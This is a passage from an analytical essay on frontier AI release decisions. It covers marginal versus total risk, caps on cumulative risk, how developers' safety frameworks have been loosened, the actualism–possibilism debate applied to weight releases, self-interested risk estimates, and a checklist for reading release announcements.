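Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a stated baseline, at least measures something the developer can change. The fifteenth developer could prevent 9.9 units of risk by withholding its model, but not the 98 units that earlier releases added. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* usually favors marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. A limit on all cyberattacks would count many that have nothing to do with AI.

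For misuse, comparisons are also easier to make than absolute estimates. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI systems that replace existing work processes.

However, a developer's marginal risk can be small because everyone else is reckless. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* disputed the post's estimate that each leading developer accounts for at least a tenth of the total risk. Their counterexample began with three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 99.2 per cent. If one developer stopped, it would still be 96 per cent, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

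The commenter is right that the share can be much smaller than a tenth, but that hardly excuses the developers. Each of the three can say that it adds only 3.2 points to the risk, although together they make a disaster almost certain. This excuse gets stronger as the other developers become more dangerous. If each had only a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, stopping any one of them would remove about a third of the total risk.

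GovAI describes a similar problem in the law. A person works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

### A ceiling on the total

The obvious fix is to keep measuring marginal risk but also cap absolute risk. With a cap of 150 units in the opening example, the first eight releases would bring the total to 147.7. The ninth would raise it to 155.1, so it would have to wait until its developer made it safer or someone reduced the risk from other sources.

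Several proposals supply parts of such a system. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends categories of expected harm, with the required precautions fixed in advance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. A regulator could apply the same idea to developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk of attacks such as ransomware against small businesses, first when criminals get no significant help from AI and then when they use it fully. Measuring from the first estimate avoids a moving baseline, though crime without AI will become harder to estimate as fewer people remember it.

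A ceiling could also be unfair, because the first eight developers would use up nearly all of the allowance and the ninth might have the safest model. A regulator could divide the allowance between developers or make them compete for it. Withdrawing an old hosted model would free some of the allowance for a new one, but an open-weight model would keep using its share until defences improved.

It is also unclear what a developer should do once the total exceeds the ceiling. A sensible rule would allow a release if it kept the total under the ceiling or clearly lowered a total that was already too high. Blocking every release would be a mistake, because some models would help defenders enough to bring the total down. British nuclear regulation suggests a way to handle risks below the ceiling. Its upper limit is 1 in 10,000, and Ziosi and colleagues note that it also treats risks below 1 in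 a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an operator may have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

The greatest difficulty is that somebody has to choose the ceiling and estimate the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that the choice is often left to AI companies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk it would tolerate in terms that outsiders could verify. Even a rough public ceiling would improve on that. Alaga and Chen more modestly ask developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

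### What the developers' policies allow

Some developers have written a moving baseline into their safety policies. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

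These conditions are worth having. The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it still allows a first drop. If another company's safeguards fell from 80 to 40 on some scale, OpenAI could lower its own from 80 to 45 and still meet the requirement. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

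The condition about overall risk is also hard to verify. GovAI explains that lowering a model's safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about another model with weaker safeguards, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Some attackers may know only the most famous model, so weakening its safeguards would give them a new opportunity.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. In 2023 the company promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures could not keep up, and it allowed for a competitor's conduct only in an extreme emergency. By October 2024 the policy had a broader clause, still in place in May 2025, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would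 then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause training when its security was inadequate. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reproduces both versions. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic said that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and that the industry would have to address the remaining risks together. It has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026, and published a marked-up comparison each time.

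The explanation has some merit. A promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and a pause by one careful company may achieve nothing if a careless one takes its place. Anthropic has also paused some of its riskier training since dropping the promise. But the new promise lapses when competitors are close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a lead.

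Under Meta's 2025 framework, the rule for a model that reached the high-risk threshold was "Do not release". Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" in the April 2026 version and disclosed the change in its list of changes. The difference is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta must still reduce the risk to moderate or lower and needs strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand deliberate attacks. But how well the new rule works depends on that evidence, and Bengio (2025), introducing an update to the International AI Safety Report, wrote that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

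Meta had made a less visible change a year earlier. In March 2025 it replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. The new text covered only models that exceeded the most capable existing ones, no longer those that matched them. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leader could follow such a policy and never have to apply it. Google DeepMind also loosened a baseline in September 2025, though Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. One threshold had compared the pace of AI research sped up by AI with the rates of 2020 to 2024, giving a doubling as an example. The revised threshold refers only to "historical rates".

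Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. For eight of the pairs, the developer published an account of the revision. A reader of those accounts could not identify 70 per cent of the weakenings and 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and including them lowers it to 48 per cent. The gap between 70 and 52 per cent nearly disappears if a vague mention counts as disclosure. Language models did much of the coding, and no person independent of Zhu checked it. Google's revision of April 2026 strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Still, someone who compares each new version only with the last may miss how far a policy has moved from the original, just as a developer can miss the growth in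 total risk.

### Professor Procrastinate

A developer can also make a release look harmless by treating the model's spread as inevitable. The spread is sometimes outside the developer's control, but at other times the developer is predicting its own behaviour. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much such predictions should count.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the problem in their 1986 article "Oughts, Options, and Actualism". In their example, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person for the job. The best outcome would be that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though he could. That would be the worst outcome, because if he had declined, the editor could have asked someone else.

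Possibilists think Professor Procrastinate ought to accept the invitation to review, because the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think he ought to decline, because he wouldn't write it if he accepted. Following possibilism can lead to no review at all. Actualism avoids that, but it seems to let him escape a duty because he is lazy.

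However, actualism does not have to excuse Procrastinate's laziness. Jackson and Pargetter advise him to decline the invitation, but they also hold that he ought to accept and write, as a single course of action. Their advice makes the best of his laziness, but he is still at fault for it, and a friend could give him the same advice and think less of him for needing it.

Now suppose a developer is considering whether to train a dangerous model. The invented figures below combine benefits and harms.

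| What the developer does | Net result |
|---|---|
| Does not train the model | 0 |
| Trains it and guards the weights well | 20 gain |
| Trains it and publishes the weights with safeguards | 30 loss |
| Trains it, guards the weights badly and loses them to thieves | 50 loss |

The developer could afford to guard the weights well but will not spend the money. After training the model, it announces that such models always leak, and that publishing the weights responsibly is better than waiting for thieves. An actualist has to agree that publishing is better, since it loses 30 and theft loses 50. But before training, an actualist would have compared the predictable loss of 30 with the zero from not training. A possibilist would have told the developer to train the model and guard it, for a gain of 20.

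Neither possibilism nor actualism, applied consistently, leads to publication. The developer gets there by switching from one to the other, justifying training by what the developer could do later and release by what it will do. For the most part, then, an agent may not excuse an act by its own later failings. Those failings can affect what it should do next, but it has to count them when it makes the first decision, and it remains responsible for them.

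The developer may have a better defence if it could not have foreseen the problem, for example if it paid for good security and a new method of attack defeated it. Publishing a safer version might then be the least bad option, but the developer could not use the same defence for its next model. It might also still be able to delete the weights, a step that Anthropic's policy included until February 2026 in case the company could not secure a model adequately.

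A safety researcher who expects the company's executives to release a model regardless is predicting what other people will do, and may be right to work on limiting the damage. The company as a whole cannot make this argument, because the executives' decisions are its own.

Developers also influence what their rivals do. While releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI came to accept that others could reproduce the largest version from public information, which presumably included its own paper. That information had already spread, which was a fair reason to think further secrecy pointless, but the time to consider this was before publishing the paper. Similarly, a company that shows a capability is possible, or sells access to a model that others can copy by distillation, should count foreseeable imitations among the effects of its decision.

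Forecasts about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies' risk estimates allow for the models they expect from competitors, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The forecasts would then be accurate partly because the companies acted on them. OpenAI's clause partly avoids this problem because it requires a system that someone is actually developing or has released, but Anthropic's 2025 clause also covered a competitor that was merely on track to cross a threshold.

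### Estimates by the party that profits

The developer that earns money from a release usually also estimates its risk. GovAI notes that companies may overestimate their own safeguards and underestimate those of competitors, and that commercial pressure can strengthen both tendencies. Rivals keep some of their safeguards confidential, which makes them easier to underestimate. Even honest assessment is difficult, as Anthropic's uncertainty about its Opus 4 model showed.

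Honest mistakes can have the same effect as bias. Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model that none of them should release, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. If that developer releases its model, and the others' policies let them relax their safeguards in response, the most optimistic judgement can weaken safeguards at all five.

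A developer can also mislead by choosing what to report. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies reported testing either the model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards or its behaviour afterwards, but not both. Both results matter because a model that refuses most dangerous requests may still be very dangerous if someone gets past the refusals, and a capable model may be reasonably safe if its refusals are strong. In their own tests, GPT-4o had strong dangerous capabilities and complied with many harmful requests. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, likewise criticise current methods for selective testing and undocumented assumptions.

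A developer that profits from a release can still estimate correctly, and it often knows the model best. The remedy is to let people without a stake in the release check the estimate and publish what they find. Reviewers whom the developer chooses and pays are better than none, but they have some reason to favor the developer.

### Harms that are hard to count

When a developer leaves out a harm because nobody can measure it, the calculation treats that harm as zero. Kleinig asks which harms the sponsors count, and the answer affects the result. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies' safety frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. That is a reasonable way to decide when to halt development, but a model can stay below every threshold for those risks and still make harassment easier or photographs less trustworthy. Ziosi and colleagues add that thresholds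 based on a model's abilities do not suit risks to fundamental rights well, and that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms nobody can quantify.

A harm can also be left out for lack of evidence. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight models excludes systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than a hosted release would. They say this openly and promise to add the risks if evidence appears. But the developer cannot see how people use downloaded weights, so the evidence may never appear.

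A developer could work out how large the unmeasured harms would have to be to change the decision, instead of inventing a precise figure for them. If a release brings 50 units of benefit and 30 of measurable harm, the unmeasured harms would change the decision only if they exceeded 20. People can often judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact amount. Benefits should be treated the same way, so a developer that leaves out public distrust as too vague should not count "empowering creativity" in favour of the release.

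### Testing a release announcement

Each of these failures leaves signs that a reader can look for.

| Possible failure | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating risk | How has the total changed since a fixed date, and what total would stop the release? | The developer compares the model only with the latest models |
| Falling standards | Would the release have met the developer's policy of two years ago? | The developer cites a competitor or a revised policy but does not explain what changed |
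| Self-made inevitability | Which of the developer's own choices made the spread likely, and can it still change them? | The developer calls the spread unavoidable but treated it as avoidable when it trained the model |
| Interested estimates | Who without a stake in the release tested the model, with and without its safeguards? | The developer reports only its own tests or only refusal rates |
| Uncounted harms | Which harms did the developer leave out, and how large would they have to be to change the decision? | The developer lists vague benefits but only measurable harms |

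A release can show a warning sign without being wrong. A small developer may be unable to estimate the total, and a policy can change for good reasons. The questions identify what the developer still has to explain.

In releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI dealt fairly well with the problem of developers estimating the risks of their own models, because it tested the model with its refusals removed and brought in outside reviewers. It dealt less well with accumulating risk, because its study set no limit on total added risk that would have stopped the release. A reader could accept OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss added little to the most severe dangers and still ask how many more increases of that size would be acceptable. The study also concentrated on biology and cybersecurity, so it cannot show whether the weights made fraud or harassment easier.
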